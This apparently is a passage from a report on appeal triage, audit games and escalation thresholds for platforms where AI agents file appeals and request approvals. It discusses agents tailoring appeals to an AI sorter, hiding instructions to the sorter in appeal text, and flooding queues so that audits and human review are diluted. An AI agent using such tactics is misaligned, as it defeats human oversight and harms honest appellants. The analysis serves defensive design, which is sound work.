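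A mistaken ruling on a test case affects every appeal in the group. Reviewers who recognise 90 per cent of well-founded appeals would wrongly reject about 60 of the 600 if they judged them separately. With a single test case, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 600 lose. Having three reviewers decide the test case by majority would reduce that to 2.8 per cent if their mistakes were independent, and would take only 20 minutes more. But they would tend to make the same mistake if the appeal was badly argued. The platform should choose several test cases, include the best-argued one, and let other appellants explain why their cases are different.

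The Medicare office also tried statistical sampling, in which a judge decides a random sample of one appellant's claims and applies the result to the rest. If an operator appealed 1,000 withheld payments, the platform's reviewers could read a random 100 of the appeals. If 90 were well founded, the platform would pay the operator 90 per cent of the total withheld. Reading them would take 17 hours instead of 167, and the estimate would probably be within six percentage points of the true share.

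Sampling is fair only if the same party owns all the claims, so that errors in one direction offset errors in the other. If 1,000 different operators had each lost one payment, the method would underpay most of them and pay some who deserved nothing. Medicare could not impose sampling even where it was suitable, and by August 2015 only one appellant, with 405 appeals, had agreed to take part.

### When the urgent queue floods

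Medicare's most successful form of triage was ordering appeals by urgency. Once patients' own appeals had priority, the average wait for them fell from 244 days for those filed in 2013 to 66 days for those filed in 2017. Meanwhile, the average wait for all appeals had reached 1,217 days. HHS still gives patients' appeals priority and decides qualifying prescription-drug appeals within ten days.

British employment tribunals have had more trouble with their urgent queue. A worker who claims their employer dismissed them for whistleblowing or certain other protected reasons has seven days to apply for interim relief. If the application succeeds, the worker gets the job back or stays on full pay until the final hearing. These are first applications, not appeals, but they compete for judges' time in the same way.

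Employment tribunals across Great Britain used to receive about 20 applications for interim relief a year. Most offices now receive about 20 a month, according to Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance the tribunals' two presidents issued in June. Many applications show signs of AI use, and the accompanying paperwork has also grown. Most fail because applicants have to show a "pretty good chance" of winning, which courts have interpreted as closer to certainty than to mere probability.

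Tribunals have to hear interim relief applications as soon as practicable, so they often postpone other hearings. That makes applying for interim relief more attractive. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper reports in *Interim relief* that some workers wait as long as four years for a final hearing, and that they keep the interim pay even if they lose. For someone earning £3,000 a month, four years' pay is worth £144,000. Filing is free, and even a 2 per cent chance of getting that sum is worth £2,880.

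The firm also found that published interim-relief decisions had roughly trebled since 2023. This is a much smaller rise than the tribunals describe, but the count leaves out cases that settled before a hearing. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* reports that open single cases grew from 45,000 to 64,000 in a year, though most of those do not involve interim relief.

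The presidents responded by limiting the work in each application. A hearing normally takes no more than three hours, including one for the judge to read and one to decide and give reasons. Tribunals can cap the number of pages, and if the parties send too much, the judge makes them choose the most important documents. At three hours each, an office with 20 applications a month still needs 60 hours of a judge's time, or about ten days of hearings. The guidance also explains how hard the test is, to discourage weak applications. This will help only if applicants read the guidance or their chatbots take it into account.

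Medicare's priority queue was probably easier to protect than an employment tribunal's, because the office could check whether a patient had filed the appeal. A worker gets an urgent tribunal hearing by alleging a protected reason for the dismissal, and the judge can assess that allegation only by holding the hearing. An agent can easily write such an allegation. The platform should base urgency on facts in its own records, such as a blocked payment that falls due tomorrow. It could also reserve a fixed number of hours for urgent appeals, so that a rush of them cannot stop all other work.

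### A short look before a full review

Short-form review is a brief look at an appeal to decide whether it deserves full review. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) calculates when this is worthwhile. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a short review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The short review shows that the chance of reversal is either 90 per cent or 10 per cent.

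Let *q* be the chance of reversal before anyone looks at the case. It has to equal the average of the two possible results, so the chance of good news is (*q* − 0.1) / 0.8. A full appeal after good news is worth 0.9 × $250,000 − $100,000, or $125,000. After bad news it would cost more than it is worth, so the case ends. The two routes then have these values:

Short review first: $125,000 × (*q* − 0.1) / 0.8 − $20,000

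Full appeal at once: $250,000 × *q* − $100,000

Below a chance of about 23 per cent, neither a short review nor a full appeal is worth its cost. Between 23 and 69 per cent, starting with a short review is better. Above that, the short review wastes money because the case will probably go to a full appeal anyway. At 30 per cent, a full appeal would lose $25,000 on average, while a short review first would gain $11,250. Short review can therefore make it worthwhile to hear appeals that would otherwise be too expensive.

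Shavell would let appellants choose between the two routes, since they know the most about their chances until the court has looked at the case. He found no legal system that offers both. About three-quarters of US appeals fail, and he thinks many of the losing appellants would choose the cheaper route.

When few appeals arrive, the platform has little use for a short review. At the earlier figures of €10 for a full review and €100 for a reversal, even an appeal with a 10 per cent chance is worth a full review, so a short review costing €2 saves nothing. During a flood, the ten minutes spent on a full review are taken from another appeal. If that other appeal had a 40 per cent chance of correcting a €100 mistake, the full review effectively costs €40 and a short one €8. These figures are in the same proportions as those in Shavell's example, so his thresholds apply.

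Agents would have no reason to choose a short review over a full one if both were free and equally fast, since they don't pay for reviewers' time. The platform could promise a short review within a day and require a deposit and a longer wait for a full one. Shavell also considers fees but sees substantial obstacles, partly because the authorities lack the information to set the fees correctly.

Short reviews can also move work to somebody else. In 2002 the US Justice Department allowed single members of the Board of Immigration Appeals to decide most cases, often by upholding the earlier decision without giving reasons. Many more immigrants then took their cases to the federal courts. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because the board was also deciding cases faster. But appellants who receive no reasons cannot tell whether anyone considered their argument, and they have little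 to lose by asking a court to consider it. If the platform's rulings are open to further appeal, it should include that later work when estimating how much work short reviews save.

### Faults that show up only across many appeals

Gelbach and Marcus (2018), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, give a reason to read appeals that would fail Shavell's test. They draw on their two-year study of disability benefits cases, including scores of interviews with judges, officials and lawyers. They accept that federal courts correct too few individual mistakes and set too few useful precedents to justify reviewing these cases for those purposes alone. Federal courts review only about 3 per cent of decisions by Social Security's judges.

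Gelbach and Marcus argue that a steady supply of cases also lets courts notice entrenched problems, a role they call "problem-oriented oversight". A court that sees many rulings by the same immigration judge may recognise bias that the agency has ignored. A court may also discover that an agency's guidance is distorting benefits decisions. Aggrieved people bring the evidence to the court, so it does not have to search for problems.

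A screen can hide this evidence. Suppose a faulty rule wrongly fines 40 agents €5 each every day. None of their appeals is worth a €10 review, so a screen based on the amount at stake would reject them all. Yet the rule takes €50,000 a year from blameless operators, assuming 250 working days, and a reviewer might discover the fault in ten minutes. Shavell's calculation could allow for this by giving a higher value to a reversal that exposes a bad rule, but the platform doesn't know which appeals would expose one until somebody reads them.

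However, the fortieth appeal about the same rule adds little. This favours reading a few appeals of every kind, including low-stakes and unpromising ones, over reading all of them. Courts still need enough cases to see a pattern, and the 25 that Medicare claimants brought to the federal courts in 2014 were probably too few.

Software can count the complaints about each rule and automated check, which reveals some patterns in appeals that nobody reads. A rule that suddenly draws 40 complaints a day deserves attention even if each complaint looks weak. But flooding can also distort these counts, so a person still has to read some of the appeals.

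### AI systems as sorters

The US Social Security Administration uses software in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes colour-coded tables of the reasons courts sent cases back to the agency. Staff used such data to find the policies behind the most mistakes, then retrained adjudicators or proposed clearer wording. They found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent and that many probably came from shortcuts.

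The agency also has an AI tool that helps adjudicators check draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem. Good results from this tool don't show that software can safely reject appeals. If the tool misses a problem, the appellant is no worse off than before the agency had it, but if screening software misses a well-founded appeal, the appellant loses without a hearing. In the EU, rejecting users' complaints with no human involvement would also conflict with the Digital Services Act.

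The screening example assumed that the sorter's mistakes were spread evenly, but they may not be. The sorter might use the same language model as the automated check that penalised the agent. Suppose 40 of the 100 founded appeals arose because that model misread one type of log entry. The sorter would probably misread those entries too and reject all 40. If it passed 90 per cent of the other 60, it would reject 46 founded appeals in total instead of ten. Appeals are most useful when the first decision was wrong, and a sorter with the same weaknesses as the first decision-maker is least reliable in those cases.

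Using a different model should help, though models trained on similar text may still share some mistakes. A sorter may also share assumptions with the model that wrote an appeal, and rate a bad argument highly for the same reason the appellant's agent used it. An operator whose agents use another model, or a person who writes without one, would then be at a disadvantage.

Agents can also learn which appeals get past the sorter, because an operator that files many appeals sees which ones reach a reviewer and can adjust the rest. If rewriting doubled the share of unfounded appeals that pass, from 10 to 20 per cent, reviewers would receive 470 appeals instead of 280. Raising the cut-off in response would mainly hurt appellants who had not learned to tailor their appeals to the sorter. Some agents might also hide instructions to the sorter in the text of an appeal.

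It would be safer to score appeals on evidence that the appellant cannot write, such as the platform's own logs and how often reviewers have reversed the same check. Withholding the sorter's reasons is less attractive because, although it makes the sorter harder to game, it also prevents honest appellants from learning what their appeals were missing. In the experiment with blocked agents described earlier, explanations reduced repeated attempts. A reasonable compromise would be to tell appellants which fact or document was missing without revealing the score.

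Reviewers would notice successful gaming fairly soon, because they read the appeals that pass. In the example, the share they grant would fall from about 30 to 19 per cent. Wrongful rejections are harder to notice because nobody reads the rejected appeals. The platform therefore needs people to read a random sample of rejected appeals, preferably mixed in with appeals that passed so that reviewers don't know what the sorter decided.

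Random checks would help few individual appellants. With the original screen, only ten of the 1,720 rejected appeals are founded, and a random sample of 100 has a 44 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The checks are much better at revealing an error that affects many appeals. If the sorter misread the log entry, 46 of 1,756 rejected appeals would be founded, and a sample of the same size would have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one. Once a reviewer had found the error, the platform could send every other rejected appeal with the same log entry to a person.

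## Dividing a fixed audit budget

Random checks can also discourage operators from filing unfounded appeals. Suppose the platform audits appeals instead of reading them all. Its reviewers fully review 144 of the day's 2,000 appeals, chosen at random, and the platform grants the other 1,856 unread. It penalizes any operator whose appeal proves unfounded.

If 100 of the 2,000 appeals are founded, reviewers will draw about seven of those, and a platform that rejects the rest without reading them will turn away 93 good cases. Granting the rest would accept those 93 along with about 1,763 unfounded appeals. Granting unread appeals makes sense only if fear of the penalty deters most unfounded ones.

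### The penalty that deters

Let *g* be what an unfounded appeal gains if nobody audits it, *F* the penalty if somebody does, and *q* the chance of an audit. Filing is worth

(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *F*

on average, which is zero or less when

*q* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*)

With 144 audits for 2,000 appeals, the audit rate *q* is 7.2 per cent, so the penalty *F* has to be about 13 times *g*, the gain from an unfounded appeal. If that gain is €100, the penalty has to be about €1,290.

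This reasoning comes from the theory of inspection games, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces to arms-control research in the 1960s. The simplest version has an inspector and one party that may break a rule. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), that party gains *d* from an undetected violation, loses *b* from a detected one and gets nothing for obeying. It obeys if its chance of escaping detection is below 1 / (1 + *d*/*b*), which is the condition above in different notation.

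Avenhaus applies a similar model to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger gains nothing from dodging the fare if the chance of a check is at least the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that means checking one trip in 20. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the rule, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them. Similarly, an agent would face a much lower risk than 7.2 per cent if it could guess which appeals the reviewers would select.

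In the ticket game, neither side commits to anything in advance, and some passengers keep dodging fares. Compliance becomes stable if the inspector announces a policy and keeps to it. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector who spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods while the other party watches. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party obeys as long as inspections remain. If the platform's reviewers used up their 144 audits by mid-afternoon, agents could file unfounded appeals for the rest of the day without risk of an audit. The reviewers should therefore draw the sample after filing closes for the day.

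Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. Avenhaus adds a probability *α* that an honest party suffers a false alarm costing *f*. The chance of escaping detection then has to be below

(*b* − *fα*) / (*b* + *d*)

so the inspector has to catch more violations to make up for the false alarms. On the platform, careful reviewers wrongly reject about one founded appeal in ten. They would draw about seven founded appeals a day, so roughly two blameless appellants would pay €1,290 every three days.

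### How volume dilutes audits

Every additional appeal lowers the chance of an audit for all the others. With *B* audits and *n* appeals, *q* is *B*/*n* and the penalty has to satisfy

*F* ≥ *g* × (*n*/*B* − 1)

| Appeals in a day | Chance of an audit | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 288 | 50 per cent | 1 × *g* |
| 864 | 17 per cent | 5 × *g* |
| 2,000 | 7.2 per cent | 13 × *g* |
| 20,000 | 0.7 per cent | 138 × *g* |

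Real penalties are seldom that high. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites Chinese fines of five to ten times turnover for unlicensed exports. Fines of that size would not be enough to deter the platform's flood.

Das and colleagues model one agency and a large population of applicants, each of whom reports a private fact such as the size of their savings. Applicants receive a payment that depends on their report, and pay a penalty if an audit finds that they lied. They prove that if the agency's budget is at most *n* × *β*, universal lying is a stable outcome under every audit rule. Here *n* is the number of applicants, and *β* is the difference between the two highest payments divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the highest. The budget needed to rule out this outcome therefore grows in proportion to the number of applicants.

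On the platform, *β* corresponds to *g* / (*g* + *F*). If the penalty *F* is five times the gain *g*, *β* is one-sixth, and ruling out a flood of 2,000 takes more than 333 audits a day.

Honest filing can also be stable. If only the 100 appellants with founded cases file, reviewers read every appeal and would catch anyone who added an unfounded one. With the same penalty but 2,000 appeals, an unfounded appeal is worth the risk. The threshold is 864 appeals, and above it each unfounded appeal makes the next one less likely to be caught. Operators who expect a flood therefore have a reason to join it, and a software update shared by many agents could push the total past 864 in one morning.

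Das and colleagues design for the worst stable outcome rather than the best. If the budget is large enough, the agency can announce that it will concentrate its audits on the highest-paid category whenever more people claim it than the known make-up of the population predicts. This threat removes the outcome in which everyone lies. It requires a reliable forecast of honest claims. A platform could base that forecast on ordinary days, but it would no longer be reliable after a faulty update had wronged hundreds of agents.

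The agency also needs a margin of safety. In a two-category example, Das and colleagues find that an audit rate just above 25 per cent makes everyone honest and gives the agency a payoff of nearly 1.9. At exactly 25 per cent, everyone may lie and the payoff falls to 0.25.

They also prove that a higher penalty never leaves the agency or society worse off, because the agency can keep the same deterrent with fewer audits. But audits in their model never penalise an honest applicant. If reviewers make mistakes, a larger penalty does more harm to each person wrongly penalised.

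*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) includes another drawback of punishment, which is that fear can make a workplace less productive. The players are an auditor, such as a hospital, and an employee who may look at one of *n* patient records without permission. The hospital can audit one record. It announces the probability of auditing each one and a level of punishment *x* between 0 and 1, and the employee then picks the most rewarding target. A punishment level of *x* reduces the hospital's payoff by *a* × *x*, even if the hospital catches nobody.

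To find the best policy, the auditor solves the problem once for each record, assuming the employee will choose that record, and keeps the best solution. Every other record then gets either no audits or just enough to make it no more tempting than the chosen one. Blocki and colleagues give an algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as the auditor wants in a reasonable computing time, but they do not test it on real audits. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several audits, but still fewer than the number of targets. In both versions, the employee cannot create new records to dilute the audits.

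### Choosing what to audit

If the penalty cannot rise far enough, the platform can use its audits more selectively, for example by dividing them equally among the 40 operators, so that each gets 3.6 a day. If every operator files 50 appeals, the chance of an audit is still 7.2 per cent. But if one operator files 1,900 appeals and the other 39 file 100 between them, reviewers can read all 100 and use the remaining 44 audits on the large operator. Its flood then no longer helps other operators' weak appeals escape review.

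The large operator still gains from volume, because the chance that any one of its appeals is audited falls to 2.3 per cent, and the penalty would have to be about 42 times the gain to deter it. The platform can remove this advantage by extrapolating from the sample, as in the Medicare office's sampling scheme. If 40 of the 44 audited appeals are unfounded, it charges the operator for about 91 per cent of all 1,900. Each extra unfounded appeal then adds one, on average, to the number the operator pays for, however few audits there are, so a charge per appeal slightly above the gain is enough to deter it.

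Extrapolation also multiplies mistakes. If reviewers sample four of an operator's 50 appeals and wrongly reject one, the operator is penalized for 12 or 13 unfounded appeals it never filed. The platform should therefore collect a larger sample, perhaps over several weeks, before it extrapolates. If the platform samples by operator, an operator could also register under many names, each of which would take audits away from its competitors.

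Weighting audits by stakes works better when the penalty is a fixed sum. Suppose 1,800 appeals are worth €40 each, 200 are worth €400 each, and the penalty is €1,000. A uniform audit rate of 7.2 per cent, or 144 audits, deters only gains of up to about €78. To deter gains of both sizes, the deterrence condition requires auditing 3.8 per cent of the small appeals and 28.6 per cent of the large ones, or about 126 audits. Avenhaus similarly finds that arms control inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable. But if the penalty is always the same multiple of the gain, every appeal needs the same audit rate, so weighting has no advantage.

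Operators could exploit this weighting by understating what an appeal is worth, so the platform should take the value from its own records. Mistaken penalties would fall mainly on appellants with a lot at stake, because reviewers would audit them more than seven times as often as the rest.

Dividing audits by operators' track records is easier to abuse. If reviewers audit only 2 per cent of trusted operators' appeals, an operator could earn trust with founded appeals and then file unfounded ones worth €100 each. It would win 49 of them on average before the first audit, gaining €4,900 against a penalty of €1,290. Less trusted operators, including newcomers and anyone whose record already contains a reviewer's mistake, would also bear more of the mistaken penalties, because they would be audited more, which gives reviewers more chances to make a mistake.

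These weaknesses are a reason to choose some audits at random from all appeals. If the platform set aside 29 of its 144 audits for this, operators could not escape them by understating stakes or building up a good record. They would have to predict or alter the draw, which would be hard if it used a public random number published after filing closes. Operators would receive mistaken penalties from these audits in proportion to how many appeals they file.

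The random share would deter few people by itself. At 2,000 appeals, each has a 1.5 per cent chance of a random audit, so the penalty for an unfounded appeal would have to be 68 times the gain to deter it. The random share is more useful for estimating how many appeals are unfounded. After 20 working days, reviewers would have 580 randomly chosen results. If 5 per cent of the appeals were unfounded, the estimate would probably be within two percentage points of the true rate.

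Random samples are less informative about rare faults. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Reviewers can oversample suspicious cases, but they must then reweight the results to reflect how common those cases are.

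Penalties that rise with repetition are lighter for people who make one mistake. For example, the penalty could be *g* for an operator's first unfounded appeal, 2*g* for the second, 4*g* for the third and so on. If an operator filed 50 hopeless appeals a day, reviewers would audit about seven of them within two days. The operator would owe 127*g*, more than the roughly 93*g* it would gain from the appeals that reviewers did not draw. It could avoid the larger penalties by changing its name, or by stopping after a few penalties and waiting for its record to expire.

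This rule would harm busy honest operators most. An operator that files 50 founded appeals a day would have 72 appeals audited over 20 working days. If reviewers wrongly rejected one in ten of those, the operator would also receive seven findings and owe 127*g*. The penalty should therefore rise with the share of audited appeals found to be unfounded. The Digital Services Act similarly uses the proportion of a user's complaints that are unfounded.

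### When filers can raise false alarms

Computer security teams have a similar problem with alerts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open electronic patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day. Software flags more than 30,000 of these accesses as suspicious, far more than the privacy officials can investigate.

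If an auditor investigates the most serious types of alert first, dishonest employees can predict which types nobody will reach. Yan and colleagues model a game between an auditor with a fixed budget and employees who each choose one record to misuse, or none. The auditor commits to investigating the types of alert in a random order, with a cap on the time spent on each type. The chance of catching a violation is roughly the share of alerts of its type that the auditor investigates.

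Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Yan and colleagues use an approximation that did better than simpler rules on six weeks of Vanderbilt's logs and on 1,000 credit card applications.

The caps would help the platform contain a flood. If reviewers used at most 60 audits a day on appeals about payments, a flood of those appeals could not take up the other 84. The flood would still dilute audits within its own category. With 1,500 appeals about payments, each would have a 4 per cent chance of an audit.

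Yan and colleagues assume that violations make up a negligible share of alerts, and that nobody would distort the number of alerts because it would not be worth it. The second assumption is reasonable for hospital staff, who would have to open many records themselves, but not for an operator whose agents can write an appeal for a cent. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) describes another model, the Cyber-alert Allocation Game, in which both sides know the number of false alerts in advance. The paper also argues that audit games are poorly suited to alerts because they assume that an attacker knows every target before choosing one, whereas false alerts are unpredictable.

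*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to appeal flooding because its attacker deliberately adds alerts. The simulated security centre receives an average of 1,919 alerts an hour and can inspect 1,920. Over two weeks, its managers can call in extra analysts for up to 28,800 more inspections. The attacker has its own budget of extra alerts, can see the backlog and how many extra inspections remain, and tries to push the average wait above four hours.

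The defender used a policy learned by trial and error. A second learning program then searched for the best attack against that policy, but it failed to overwhelm the centre as long as the attacker had fewer extra alerts than the defender had extra inspections. Shah and colleagues also show that the defender has a best achievable guarantee against any attacker, and that its strength depends on the two budgets.

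The reserve was about 4.5 per cent of the centre's normal capacity, so the result applies only to small floods. An appeals team that can decide 144 cases a day would need a much larger reserve to withstand 2,000.

Shah and colleagues then found an attack that worked. The defender could add inspections only in blocks of 60, and the simulation had restricted the attacker to blocks of the same size. Once they lifted the attacker's restriction, it could send a few alerts at a time, make the defender use whole blocks on them, and overwhelm the centre when the reserve was gone. Retraining the defender against this attack made it robust, and another search found no further harmful attacks. A platform that calls in an extra reviewer for a full day whenever the queue passes a fixed length would have the same weakness, because a single appeal could push the queue past that length and use up a day of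 reviewer time.

### What a penalty means for an agent

All these models assume that whoever decides to cheat also bears the penalty and takes it into account, but an AI agent may do neither. For agents without memory between sessions, *Deliberative Curation* treats sanctions as a way to contain damage, for instance by limiting how often the agents can act.

As with deposits, deterrence has to work through the operator. An operator whose agents file 50 hopeless appeals a day would receive three or four penalties a day, totaling about €4,600 at €1,290 each, which is hard to overlook. An operator that files one unfounded appeal a week might go three months without a penalty and have little reason to check its agent.

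The platform can also collect only what the operator has. An operator with €500 in its account and no plans to return risks only €500, whatever the official penalty. Operators would have to deposit about €2.6 million in total to guarantee €1,290 for each of 2,000 appeals, which would deter many small operators with good cases from appealing. An audit can also come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers inspections that work only if they detect a violation within a critical time. On the platform, that would be the time before an operator withdraws its gains, so the platform should hold payments from unread appeals until the auditors have finished.

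Audits remain useful even if they deter nobody. If all 2,000 appeals keep arriving, 144 audits will catch about 137 of the 1,900 unfounded ones, and the other 1,763 will cost the platform about €176,000 a day at €100 each. But the platform can also use the audits to estimate the share of appeals that are unfounded, here 95 per cent, to within about four percentage points. That is good evidence that it should stop granting appeals unread. The seven founded appeals in the sample may also expose a faulty check, and repairing it would help every agent it affects.

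One audit can also stop many later filings if it reveals a broken agent. *Deliberative Curation* proposes to separate malfunction from abuse by the pattern of errors, treating random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of intent. A malfunctioning agent is quarantined, with its submissions placed in a low-priority queue, and faces ordinary sanctions only if its operator fails to repair it in time. This distinction may be hard to draw for appeals, because a retry loop repeats the same mistake systematically without any intent.

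## Escalation thresholds

An escalation threshold determines which agent actions a person sees before they take effect, whereas audits cover actions agents have already taken. On the invented platform, the same four reviewers would also have to answer escalations, so a threshold set too low could exhaust them even if nobody appealed.

### A reviewer who never tires

Suppose that software estimates the chance *p* that a proposed action is harmful. The harm would cost *D*, a review costs *r*, and the reviewer never tires or makes a mistake. Letting the action through costs *p* × *D* on average, while a review costs *r* whatever the reviewer finds. The platform should therefore escalate when

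*p* × *D* > *r*

which puts the threshold at *p* = *r* / *D*. At €10 a review, an action that could do €1,000 of damage is worth escalating if the chance of harm is above 1 per cent. If it could do only €50 of damage, the threshold is 20 per cent.

A reviewer who catches only a share *k* of harmful actions prevents less harm, so the condition becomes *p* × *k* × *D* > *r*. If *k* is one half, both thresholds double. A less reliable reviewer should therefore receive fewer cases.

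Each escalation also lengthens the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can either answer a question or pass it to a human expert. The best policy is to pass it on when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the expert's time plus the cost of the extra waiting. In the simplest case, where *b* cases are waiting and no more arrive, adding one costs

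*h* × (*b* + 1) / *m*

in delay, where *h* is the daily cost of keeping a case waiting and *m* is the number of cases decided per day. With *h* at €10 and *m* at 144, this adds almost nothing to the €10 review when the queue is empty. It adds another €10 when a day's work is waiting, and €129 when 1,856 cases are waiting, as after the flood of appeals. The threshold for an action that could do €1,000 of damage then rises from 1 per cent to 2 and finally to 13.9 per cent.

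The system also learns through escalation, since in this setup only the expert's answer shows whether the language model was right. If the software wrongly rates some kind of answer as reliable, it stops passing those answers on and the mistake goes uncorrected. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts from a pessimistic estimate and relaxes it as expert answers accumulate. They tested it on mathematical and medical questions and assumed that the experts are always right.

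### When each review weakens the next

Real reviewers tire, so the software that decides what to escalate (the guard) also affects how well they review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this effect. Turan, an independent researcher, hand-labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files, and deliberately included many hard cases. Of the 125 actions, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 deserved to be blocked. The guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It escalated every action whose score reached the threshold.

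Turan set a penalty of 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. With a reviewer who never tired, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything. Under these penalties, an action that is either safe or should be blocked is worth escalating once the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2 per cent, and the guard could seldom rule out a chance that high. To catch every dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too. Using a stronger language model helped only slightly.

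Turan then assumed that the reviewer's reliability after *n* reviews follows this curve:

*k*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20 per cent. With a capacity *C* of 25, that happens at the 65th review. The simulation gave these results:

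| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 per cent | 56 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 25 | 64 per cent | 42 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 50 | 72 per cent | 22 per cent | 39 per cent |

Escalating everything is worse at each capacity because harmless requests wear the reviewer out before some of the dangerous ones arrive. However, the safest rate also wears the reviewer out. Escalating 64 per cent of 125 actions means 80 reviews, more than three times a capacity of 25. This is still safer than escalating less because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, whereas nobody checks the actions that the guard lets through.

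The result also depends on the order of review. If the reviewer could read the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end would not affect how the riskier ones are reviewed. Under Turan's curve, escalating everything would then never let more harm through than escalating fewer actions. Reviewers of appeals can often sort a day's cases by risk, but an approval gate has to answer each request while the agent waits.

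These figures come from a simulation in which no person reviewed anything. Turan assumed the shape of the curve and acknowledges that the main result follows from that assumption. The labels are one person's judgements. To test whether others would agree, Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. The best threshold may therefore depend on whose idea of risk the platform adopts, but one model in three roles is weak evidence of how much real reviewers would disagree.

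In another simulation, a large number of harmless requests made the tired reviewer more likely to approve a harmful one. Escalating fewer routine actions delayed this effect but did not prevent it.

### What people approve in practice

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

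This supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse with each request, but not the assumption that they start out perfect. In the threshold rule, *k* would fall from 0.17 to 0.05, so the minimum risk that justifies asking would be roughly 3.4 times as high for a tired user as for a fresh one. The true effect of fatigue may be smaller, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code.

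The experiment compared the testers with auto mode, Anthropic's own automated reviewer, so the company has an interest in the result. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so asking a person about every command it approved would have added little protection.

Approval rates are hard to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Anthropic sees this contrast as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. Reflex is probably part of the explanation, but people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Most prompts also concern routine commands that a careful person would approve.

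Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report an even higher approval rate for a reviewer that doesn't tire. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of the actions escalated by the company's coding agent, Codex. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where the agent may act freely. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and only three cases ended with a question to the user. A 97 per cent approval rate is therefore compatible with careful review, and the planted command, like a seeded appeal, is a better test of carelessness.

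Too many prompts can also lead users to switch them off. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. A somewhat higher threshold, which triggers fewer prompts, may protect users better than a strict one they switch off.

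### The trouble with a threshold that moves

Raising the threshold seems sensible if reviewers' time becomes more valuable as the queue grows. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI-written drafts and finds that more drafts go out without review as congestion rises. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its error tolerance to keep referrals within a fixed review budget. If the platform raised its threshold in this way, people would see a smaller share of risky actions as the number of actions grew, just as the chance of an audit falls with volume.

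Raising the escalation threshold as the queue grows protects reviewers' attention but, like a default rule that loosens with the queue, it lets anyone who can lengthen the queue reduce scrutiny. On a quiet day, the platform would escalate an action with a 10 per cent chance of doing €1,000 of damage. With 1,856 cases waiting, the threshold rises to 13.9 per cent and the same action goes ahead without review. In Saketos and colleagues' model, nothing can be escalated when the queue is full, so the language model's answer stands however doubtful it is.

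A fixed threshold closes this route but lets a flood of appeals exhaust the reviewers. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when decisions are made much faster than people can verify them, approval becomes only a formality.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best threshold rises with the backlog but falls when the automated system becomes less reliable, for instance because of adversarial activity. An attack can increase the backlog and reduce reliability at the same time. The platform can measure its backlog immediately but may not discover the attack until later, so a threshold that responds only to the backlog will rise when it should fall. The model also has a limit beyond which no threshold can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly.

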